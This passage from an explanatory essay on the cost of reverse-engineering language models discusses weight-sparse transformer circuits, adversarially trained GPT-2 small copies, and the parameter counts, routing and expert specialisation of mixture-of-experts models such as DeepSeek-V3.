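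Two neurons in the first MLP read these values and write two new ones. One is positive after either kind of quotation mark, so it shows where a string began. The other is positive after a double quotation mark and negative after a single one, so it shows which kind began the string.

An attention head in a later layer then takes its key from the value that indicates where the string began. Its query at the last token is constant, so the last token attends to the opening quotation mark and ignores the text in between. The head copies the value for the kind of mark to the last token. The model predicts a double closing mark if that value is positive and a single one if it is negative.

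The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues were therefore optimistic that someone could work out the circuit without knowing its task in advance. A complete account of a model would require working out circuits this way, because nobody has a list of all the tasks a model can do.

They worked out two other circuits by hand, and each of the three took about a day.

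| Circuit | Main parts | Edges to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Tracking whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 attention channels | 100 |
| Closing a flat or a nested list | 6 channels | 283 |

The figure for lists leaves out another 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues thought it would be hard to trace that circuit without knowing the task. They chose all three circuits because the circuits looked simple, so the average circuit would probably take longer than a day.

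The list circuit also let them predict the model's mistakes. One head averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, and a later head predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Since the average falls as a list gets longer, the model should fail on long nested lists, and it did. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should raise the average, and adding one did make the model close two brackets. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

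Freezing a node at its average is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which Variengien applied to GPT-2 small's name circuit. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. A post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicates their main results but presents evidence that the circuits differ from what the model computes. If so, part of the 16-fold difference may come from the search finding small substitutes for the model's own method.

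### Ability, circuit size and cost

Gao and colleagues varied the total number of weights and the number of nonzero weights separately. The models they compared had 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights and roughly ten million to a billion weights in total.

Among models with the same total number of parameters, those with fewer nonzero weights were worse at predicting code but had smaller circuits, so parameter count alone doesn't determine circuit size. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made it better at predicting code and also made its circuits smaller. The proportional rule would suggest larger circuits, although the researchers measured circuits for 20 tasks and not the work of explaining everything the model does.

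Longer training improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger, while the number of parameters stayed the same.

Circuit size is only one measure of how easy a model is to explain. Gao and colleagues also tried replacing the activity of each node with one of two values, on or off. When this works, a researcher has to explain only when a node is active, not how strongly. The results were noisy, but the replacement generally worked better in models with more total weights and in those with more nonzero weights. So at a fixed total, reducing the number of nonzero weights shrank the circuits but generally made their nodes harder to treat as on or off.

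Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the hardware for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, by a member of the project, calls the extra compute "a terrible cost".

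Gao and colleagues also could not scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than GPT-2 small has, while keeping the models interpretable. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this limit as a challenge.

### Total and nonzero parameters

A model with a billion weights, of which a million are nonzero, has two parameter counts. Under the proportional rule, reverse engineering it would take eight times as much work as GPT-2 small if we count all the weights, but less than a hundredth as much if we count only the nonzero ones.

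The argument from information supports a count close to the number of nonzero weights. A zero has no value to record, so a description of the model needs only the positions and values of the nonzero weights. As Gao and colleagues point out, the number of bits needed for each position grows with the logarithm of the total number of weights. Recording the positions of a million nonzero weights takes about 4.7 bits each if they are scattered among ten million weights, and about 11.4 bits each if they are scattered among a billion. With 16 bits for each value, this hundredfold increase in the total makes the description only about a third longer, from 20.7 to 27.4 bits per nonzero weight.

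The nonzero count can still understate the work. If a model is widened until it has a hundred times as many parameters, it has about ten times as many neurons. Each neuron has fewer connections, but a researcher who describes the model neuron by neuron has about ten times as many neurons to describe, unless many of them are inactive.

Gao and colleagues gave their models a dense table of how likely each token is to follow each other token, so that the sparse weights wouldn't have to store these statistics. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Several of the models have fewer nonzero weights than that, so even the reported nonzero counts apparently exclude the table. Like GPT-2 small's token embedding, the table has many parameters but probably takes little work to explain.

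The choice of count also affects any claim about how much of a model researchers have explained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers have explanations of their own. The paper adds the zeros, which are trivial to explain, and concludes that, unlike in dense models, a large fraction of all the parameters can be explained one by one. But in a model where 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, counting the zeros would make the model 99.9% explained even if researchers had explained none of the nonzero weights.

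In an ordinary dense model the two counts are nearly the same. Mixture-of-experts models raise a related problem because they use only some of their weights on each token. However, Gao and colleagues mention an account of superposition in which a dense model approximates a much larger sparse network. If that account is right, the relevant count for a dense model could be the number of connections in the larger network, which nobody knows.

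### Do the results apply to existing models?

The sparse models are new, so their small circuits may reveal little about how hard it is to explain an existing dense model. Leo Gao, who led the project, addressed this objection in a footnote to his post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He had written in the post that a sparse model needs only about half a dozen channels and neurons for a behaviour roughly as complex as the one GPT-2 small's name circuit performs. He accepted that using new models makes the comparison harder, but guessed that researchers could extend the techniques to existing ones.

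Some early evidence supports this. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with two small translators, called bridges, at each layer. One converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other converts them back. Training also requires the text predictions to stay close to the dense model's when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

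The researchers then changed the value in the sparse model that records the kind of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, also worked but had a weaker effect. Both experiments changed only a single value and used a dense model with only four layers. The sparse model's circuit could differ from the dense model's in ways that these experiments didn't test.

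Bridges don't reduce the compute needed to train a sparse model, and Gao and colleagues think that fully interpreting a frontier model this way is infeasible. They suggest bridging a frontier model only on a narrow set of texts, such as those involving deception. They also hope to build interpretable models with abilities up to GPT-3's and look for patterns that recur in larger models.

Nobody has fully explained a sparse model either. OpenAI states that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted. Gao's post adds that neurons and connections picked at random are generally much less interpretable than those in the circuits the team isolated. If the rest of the model is harder to understand, the day spent on each circuit is a poor basis for estimating the work needed to explain the whole model.

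Guide Labs, a company that trains models designed to be interpretable, claims that such models become easier to interpret as they grow. Its models have an extra module before the output that splits the final activations into more than 33,000 concepts labelled in advance, other concepts discovered in training, and a remainder. In Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), the company fitted four measures of this module to the formula

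measure = limit ± (A × P^−α + B × D^−β)

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other values come from the fit. The measures are how accurately the module detects the labelled concepts, how well it separates them from the discovered ones, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how closely the learned concepts match their labels. All four improved with more compute. Detection and separation depended mostly on parameters, while the match with labels depended mostly on data. The formula accounted for 62% to 94% of the variation between models.

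These are the company's own results about its product. The four measures cover only the module at the end of the model, not the layers that compute its input. A larger model could therefore score better on all four even if those layers were harder to reverse engineer.

### GPT-2 small trained in two ways

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training seven copies of the published GPT-2 small on the same billion tokens in the same order. One copy, the standard one, trained normally, and the other six used adversarial training at different strengths. Before each update in adversarial training, a ten-step search looks for small changes to the token embeddings that make the model's predictions worse, and the model then learns from both the original and the altered embeddings. All seven copies have the same design and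 number of parameters.

The main comparison is between the standard copy and the adversarially trained copy that best resisted such changes. Both remained good at the name task, preferring the right name to the wrong one in 99.6% and 99.4% of sentences respectively. Elimadi then compared them on three measures:

- **Autoencoder error.** Sparse autoencoders with 12,288 entries rebuilt the activations at one point in each copy. The error was 2.65% lower for the adversarially trained copy.
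- **Features in use.** On the name task, 1,612 autoencoder features were active at the names and the last token in the standard copy, compared with 1,196 in the adversarially trained one.
- **Circuit size.** Elimadi treated each head and MLP as one part, which gives 32,491 possible connections, and looked for the fewest that could reproduce the model's preference for the right name.

To find the circuits, a method ranked the connections by importance and kept the top ones. The other connections carried activations from a sentence with the names swapped. Faithfulness is 0% when every connection carries those activations and 100% for the intact model.

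| Faithfulness required | Connections, standard copy | Connections, adversarially trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The autoencoder results suggest that the adversarially trained copy is simpler, but its circuit is smaller than the standard copy's only when circuits must be at least 90% faithful. At 95% faithfulness, the standard copy needs eight times as many connections as the adversarially trained copy, or about half of all the connections in the model. Under the proportional rule, the two copies should take equal work to reverse engineer.

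The measures can disagree because the autoencoder measures describe the activations at one point, while circuit size describes how parts of the model affect one another. A model could represent the names with a few clean features but have a large circuit because it moves them along many parallel routes, such as the backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found. A model could also have few important connections that each carry a complicated mixture of features. Elimadi's method would give this model a small circuit because it counts each connection once, however much information passes through it.

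Circuit size also depends on the required faithfulness. The standard copy's faithfulness rises only from 87% to 91% between 1,000 and 8,000 connections, so a small change in the requirement can change the circuit size severalfold. At a requirement of 85%, six of the seven copies needed 1,000 connections, even though the number of active features fell from about 1,600 to about 1,200 as adversarial training became more effective.

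The eightfold difference at 95% is also less secure than it looks, because the score doesn't always rise as connections are added. The adversarially trained copy reaches 97% with 2,000 connections but falls to 92% with 4,000. If the score had to stay above 95% as more connections were added, the adversarially trained copy would need 8,000 connections and the standard copy 16,000, a twofold difference. Under this stricter rule, the difference at 90% would still be fourfold.

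Elimadi found the same pattern in all four adversarially trained copies that passed a check on whether their resistance was real, and in another pair of copies trained on different text. But each result comes from one run on 200 sentences, and the method tried only 16 circuit sizes, so a circuit size reported as 4,000 could be anything above 2,000. The name task was the only one on which the copies performed equally well. On the greater-than task, the adversarially trained copy scored 0.44, compared with 0.67 for the standard copy, so its circuit there may be smaller because it does the task less well.

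## Mixture-of-experts models: total and active parameters

GPT-2 small uses all the weights in its layers on every token, but many of the largest models today use only a small share of theirs. These mixture-of-experts models divide most of their weights into separate blocks, called experts, and send each token through a few of them. They have two parameter counts, the total and the number active on any one token. The proportional rule gives a forecast about twenty times larger with the total than with the active count.

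### How routing works

In most of these models, the attention half of a layer works as usual, and a set of experts takes the place of the MLP. Each expert is a small MLP with its own neurons, and a router chooses the experts for each token. DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese AI company, described the procedure in the technical report on its model DeepSeek-V3. Most layers of that model have 256 experts to choose from, and each token uses eight of them:

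1. The router has a list of weights for each expert, as long as the model's width. It multiplies this list by the token's list of values, adds up the products and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1.
2. It adds a small correction to each expert's score and picks the eight highest.
3. It divides the eight original scores by their sum, which gives eight shares that add up to 1.
4. Each chosen expert processes the token's list. The layer adds their outputs together in proportion to the shares, along with the output of a ninth expert that processes every token, and the result goes into the residual stream.

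Suppose a layer had only four experts and chose two. If the scores were 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the router would pick the first and second. A correction of −0.2 would lower the second expert's score to 0.4, and the router would pick the third instead. The shares would then be 0.8/1.3 and 0.5/1.3, or 62% and 38%.

The corrections spread tokens evenly over the experts. Without something like them, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. After each training step, DeepSeek slightly lowered the correction of every overloaded expert and raised the others. The choice of experts therefore depends partly on how heavily each one was used during training, as well as on what the token means.

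### Counting the weights in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek reports a total of 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active on each token. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (Zhang and Su, 2025) lists the sizes of the matrices, so both figures are easy to check.

The model has a width of 7,168 and 61 layers. The first three layers have ordinary MLPs, and each of the other 58 has 257 experts, including one that processes every token. Each expert has 2,048 neurons and three matrices that connect them to the residual stream, for a total of 3 × 7,168 × 2,048, or about 44 million weights, which is about a third of the size of GPT-2 small.

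| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Total parameters | Active on one token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 58 layers | 656.5 billion | 23.0 billion |
| Attention, 61 layers | 11.4 billion | 11.4 billion |
| MLPs, first three layers | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Routers, 58 layers | 0.1 billion | 0.1 billion |
| Token embedding and output matrix | 1.9 billion | 0.9 billion |
| Whole model | 671 billion | 36.6 billion |

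The embedding is a lookup table, so each token uses only one row. The experts hold 98% of the parameters but only 63% of the active ones. Attention holds less than 2% of the total but nearly a third of the active parameters, because every token uses all of it.

Mistral announced a larger model of this kind, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) cites technical documentation that gives 1.05 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active parameters. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, written after Mistral released the weights, gives 52 billion active parameters.

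| | Total, relative to GPT-2 small | Active, relative to GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5,410 times | 298 times |
| Mistral Large 4 (49 billion active) | 8,470 times | 395 times |

### Which count fits which task

A complete account of a mixture-of-experts model has to cover its total parameters. An expert that is idle on one token is used on others, and a harmful mechanism could be in an expert that the router rarely chooses. Idle experts also differ from the zeros in a weight-sparse model, which have no value to record, because an idle expert has 44 million ordinary weights that the model uses when the router picks it.

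DeepSeek's benchmark results suggest that the idle experts store much of the model's factual knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, DeepSeek-V3 scored 82.9%, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, scored 82.7%. Qwen2.5 72B also uses all its parameters, about twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 uses per token, but scored 71.9%. The scores follow the total parameter count more closely than the active count, although the companies trained these models on different data.

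The active count suits a narrower question, such as why the model produced a particular token. It can still be too low, because that token also depends on earlier tokens, which may have used different experts. If each token chose its eight experts at random, a text of 22 tokens would use about half of the experts in a layer, and a text of 100 tokens about 96%. Routers don't choose at random, so a real text probably uses fewer.

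The compute for each run of an experiment on a mixture-of-experts model grows with the active parameters, but the hardware has to hold all the parameters. According to Zhang and Su, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 1,250 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Lautier reports that Mistral Large 4 takes up about 610 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, and that Mistral asks for four data-centre processors to run it.

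### Experts as separate parts

The total parameter count may overstate the work if each expert performs one function that a researcher can study in isolation. DeepSeek-V3 has 14,906 experts, fewer than half the number of neurons in GPT-2 small. If one label per expert were enough, having people check every label would cost about $33,000, based on the estimate of $2.20 per check in the crowd-worker study of image neurons.

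Dividing a model into experts reduces the work only if an expert is easier to explain than the same number of weights in a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token. If an expert took as much work as any other 44 million weights, 14,906 experts would take nearly as much as the proportional rule predicts for the whole model.

#### A toy model with experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this on tiny networks in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. They extended the method of the 2022 toy-model paper, in which a network is trained to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild the list. In their version, a router sends each input to one or more experts, each with its own few dimensions.

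In the main comparison, 100 features had to fit into 20 dimensions. The dense network had all 20 in one block. The others divided the same 20 among 4 experts with 5 dimensions each, 10 experts with 2, or 20 experts with 1.

The researchers measured superposition as the number of features per dimension. Each feature counts as about 1 if the network represents it fully and 0 if the network ignores it. They added up these values and divided by the number of dimensions, weighting each expert by how often the router used it. A result above 1 means features share dimensions.

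The dense network had the most features per dimension. Networks with more experts had fewer, and all the networks with experts stayed close to one feature per dimension. This is because the router can send features to different experts, where they can't interfere with each other. By this measure, a model with experts can have fewer features than a dense model with the same number of parameters.

The networks with experts were cleaner than the dense network but rebuilt their inputs less accurately at every level of feature rarity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. They were cleaner partly because they represented fewer features, and a language model that needed the missing features would have to store them somewhere.

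Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 toy networks, each with 10 experts and random starting weights. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature separately from others, 387 represented one this way and 152 represented two or more. When the researchers instead set the router's starting weights so that each expert began with a few features, more experts specialised, mostly in the most important of those features. What an expert does may therefore depend on the network's random starting weights.

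The paper also describes an idealised network that removes superposition completely by giving every possible combination of features its own expert. With 100 features and at most five present at once, that would take about 75 million experts. The paper warns that its features are artificial and independent, its networks have no attention, and its results may not carry over to real language models.

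#### Probing real experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in twelve language models, some with experts and some dense. They chose 58 concepts, including parts of speech, kinds of code and LaTeX features. For each concept they collected about 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it.

They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the concept from the activity of 1 to 64 neurons. They chose the neurons whose average activity differed most between examples and non-examples of the concept. If one neuron is enough, the concept probably has a neuron of its own, but if the probe needs dozens, the model has spread the concept over many neurons. The researchers tried every layer and every expert and kept the best result for each concept.

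In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often detected a concept almost as well as 64 neurons. In dense models with a similar number of active parameters, single neurons did much worse. The advantage was larger in models whose routers chose a smaller share of the experts for each token. It was smallest in Mixtral 8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts, and larger in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about a sixteenth.

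Herbst and colleagues compared two models from the same family to separate the effect of routing from the effect of size. OLMoE-1B-7B has 7 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active, while the dense OLMo-7B uses all 7 billion. OLMoE did better on single neurons. Total parameter count can't explain the difference, because it is about the same in both models.

Two features of the test favour mixture-of-experts models. The researchers tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. They also had far more candidates to search, since OLMoE has 1,024 experts while a dense model has one MLP per layer, and a larger search is more likely to find a good neuron. The result still has some value, but for both reasons the average neuron could be less clean than the best one.

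#### One label per expert

Herbst and colleagues also tried to describe whole experts. For each one, they found the 20 texts on which the expert made its largest change to the residual stream, along with the words it made more likely at those points. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote a one-sentence label. To test the label, the same model had to pick out 10 texts on which the expert was active from a set of 20. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of texts picked that were right) and recall (the share of the right texts that were picked):

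F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Most experts scored above 0.8, in layers from three models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. Their labels describe narrow tasks. An expert in an early layer of OLMoE completes chemical names that end in fragments such as "-amine", and one in a late layer closes brackets in LaTeX. Another expert, in Qwen3-30B-A3B, responds to the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts. The researchers concluded that experts do specific tasks, rather than specializing in broad subjects such as biology or simply processing particular words.

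To check this, they wrote sentences in which an expert's label predicted both where it would be active and which word it would favour. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, an expert that completes idioms should be active on the second "the" and favour "room". They tested 30 OLMoE experts on 20 sentences each. In the sentences written for it, the expert was usually among the eight largest contributors to the predicted word. In about 80% of sentences written for other experts, the router didn't choose it.

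This evidence is weaker than it sounds. OLMoE's router picks eight of 64 experts per token, so reaching the top eight may mean little more than that the router picked the expert. By chance, it would pick any given expert 12.5% of the time. The right expert came up much more often than that, so the sentences do show that the labels predict routing.

They also measured how far each expert's favoured words differed from the average for its layer, after sorting the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 groups. In late layers, the differences were much larger with 5,000 groups, which they took as a sign that those experts have narrow tasks. Some of this increase would appear for almost any expert, because merging groups usually hides differences between experts and can't create them.

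### Why the total may understate the work

Someone who explained every expert in DeepSeek-V3 would still have to explain when the model uses each one. The routers, which choose the experts for each token, have 106 million weights. That is 0.016% of the model's parameters, but 86% as many as GPT-2 small has. A router scores each expert using a single list of weights, so the scores are simple to calculate. But whether an expert gets a token also depends on the scores of the other 255 experts in its layer, so no list can be understood by itself.

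Balancing the load across experts makes it harder for them to specialise cleanly. If the experts in a DeepSeek-V3 layer all have equal loads, each one processes 8/256 of the tokens, or about 3%. If 20% of the text is computer code, no single expert could process all of it, so several would have to share the subject. If 0.1% of the text is about patents, one expert could process all of that and still have about 97% of its capacity left, which other subjects would fill. A researcher might therefore have to study many experts to learn how the model handles one subject, and look at text on many subjects to learn what one expert does.

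The experts also work in combinations. The number of ways for a router to choose 8 experts from 256 is

256! / (8! × 248!) ≈ 4 × 10^14

in every layer. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even if every token had made a different choice, training would have used less than 4% of the possible ones. A new text could lead to a combination that never occurred in training.

A researcher doesn't necessarily have to study every combination of eight experts separately, because the layer adds up the experts' outputs. Someone who knew what each of the 256 experts did to any token could work out the combined output of any eight. This works only within one layer, though. Later layers and routers respond to the sum, and their response to eight outputs together can differ from the sum of their responses to each. ARC's 432-parameter network posed a similar problem, because it had too many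 on-off patterns to check each one.

The number of possible combinations of experts grows far faster than the number of parameters. If DeepSeek built a version with 512 experts in each layer and still used eight per token, the total would rise to about 1.3 trillion parameters and the active count would barely change. The number of possible choices of eight experts in a layer would rise about 270-fold. The number of pairs of experts in different layers, which matters if an expert's output affects what later experts do, would rise fourfold. As total parameters increase, the work therefore grows with an exponent of about 1 if it is measured by the number of experts, 2 if by pairs and 8 if by choices. The exponent is close to 0 for the work of explaining a single token.

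### RouterInterp

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested whether experts specialise cleanly. They distinguish experts that each cover one coherent domain, such as medical text, from experts that each cover several narrow, unrelated topics, much as a polysemantic neuron does. They call the second pattern superposed specialisation. Text has far more topics than a layer has experts, so topics must share experts in both cases, and the two differ in whether the topics that share an expert are related.

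They give two reasons to expect a single expert to handle unrelated topics. Topics that rarely occur together, such as C++ code and cooking, can share an expert's neurons with little interference. And if training balances the load across experts within small batches of text, a batch that is mostly about one subject has to be spread over many experts. The second reason looks weak for OLMoE, because its training batches have 4 million tokens each and probably cover most broad subjects.

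#### What the experts' features have in common

The researchers used OLMoE and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts in each layer and uses four per token. They applied sparse autoencoders to the residual stream and looked for the 20 features that did most to make the router choose a given expert. They had a language model describe each feature and sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

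An expert's 20 features would all fall into one group if it had a single coherent domain, and into about 16.6 groups on average if they were a random selection. In the deepest layer tested, they fell into an average of 10.8 groups for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b. Lasy and colleagues interpret this as evidence for superposed specialisation because the experts cover many groups, though their topics are more closely related than random ones.

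They also checked whether broad subjects go to particular experts. They ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal documents and code, through gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they compared the share of its tokens that came from each source with that source's share of all the text. Most ratios were close to 1. A few experts received much more text from one source, such as code from GitHub, than that source's overall share would predict. Mixtral's developers had earlier reported no "obvious patterns" by topic in their model.

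#### Describing when the router picks an expert

Their method for explaining routing, also called RouterInterp, starts from a margin, which is the expert's score minus the lowest score that would get it chosen. A feature matters to the expert if removing it would shrink that margin. They take the 45 features that matter most and collect two sets of texts for each. The feature is active in both sets, but the router chose the expert in only one. Claude Sonnet 5 compares the sets and writes a single description of when the router picks the expert.

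A second language model then uses the description to predict which of 100 texts involve the expert (15 do). The table gives the average F1 scores.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of tokens that often go to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels made as in Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Using features clearly helps, but the descriptions are far from complete. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, only 47% of the texts that the descriptions picked out had used the expert, and the descriptions picked out 64% of the texts that had. In another experiment, a classifier with access to all the active features predicted the router's choices in one layer of gpt-oss-20b with a score of 0.73, so part of the difficulty is in turning the features into a readable description. Going from 25 to 45 features made each description about 90 tokens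 longer but raised the score by only 0.03.

The low scores for the labels made in the style of Herbst and colleagues are consistent with the earlier result above 0.8, because the two tests differed. The earlier test used equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 0.67. In the new test, 15 of every 100 texts are positive, and the same program would score 0.26. The earlier test also drew its positives from the texts on which the expert had the largest effect, while the new one includes any text on which the router chose the expert. As with single neurons, the strongest cases are easier to describe than the ordinary ones. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the labels were too narrow and scored zero in the new test.

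### How each side can answer

The evidence from RouterInterp concerns which tokens reach an expert, while Herbst and colleagues studied what the expert does with them. An expert that closes brackets might receive tokens from mathematics, code and legal citations. Sorting its features by meaning would put them into several groups, although the expert had only one job. Lasy and colleagues raise the possibility that experts group tokens by the processing they need instead of by their content. If so, a researcher would need a long description of when the model uses an expert but a short one of what the expert does.

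They can also reply that Chaudhari and colleagues' work on toy networks measured how cleanly an expert stores its features, but an expert can store each feature cleanly even if the features are unrelated.

Other work seems to show that experts specialise in broad areas. DeepSeek compared two 16-billion-parameter models and found that experts specialised more by subject in the one that balanced the load on its experts over whole batches of text instead of within each document. Bandarkar and colleagues found experts that respond mainly to particular languages. Fayyaz and colleagues showed that switching off a small set of experts can reliably toggle a model's safety refusals. A method called REAP can remove half of a model's experts and keep most of its ability on a single task such as writing code.

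Lasy and colleagues reply that these results show only that an expert takes part in a behaviour. An expert that is often active on Spanish text may mostly do other things. Knowing that it takes part may be enough to change the model's behaviour, but a complete account must also explain the other things it does.

The disagreement matters most for models with many more experts than the ones these researchers tested. Their results are encouraging for such models, since neurons were cleaner when routing picked a smaller share of the experts, and DeepSeek-V3 picks only 1 in 32. Herbst and colleagues left DeepSeek-V3 out because they lacked the memory to run it, but they expected their findings to hold for it. Lasy and colleagues cite designs with far more experts than usual whose routing is easier to interpret, though those designs use more experts than is efficient.

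RouterInterp also gives a rough estimate of the work involved. If every expert that DeepSeek-V3's routers choose from needed 45 features, describing the routing would take about 668,000 features, compared with 14,848 labels if each expert had only one. This would require 58 sparse autoencoders, one for each layer with a router, on a model more than 30 times the size of the largest that Lasy and colleagues tested.

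OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4, so the method can be used on a model that Erdil estimates has 1.8 trillion parameters. But an autoencoder on the residual stream works on the sum of everything the layers have added, so it can find a feature without showing which expert produced it. A complete account would still have to connect the features to the experts.
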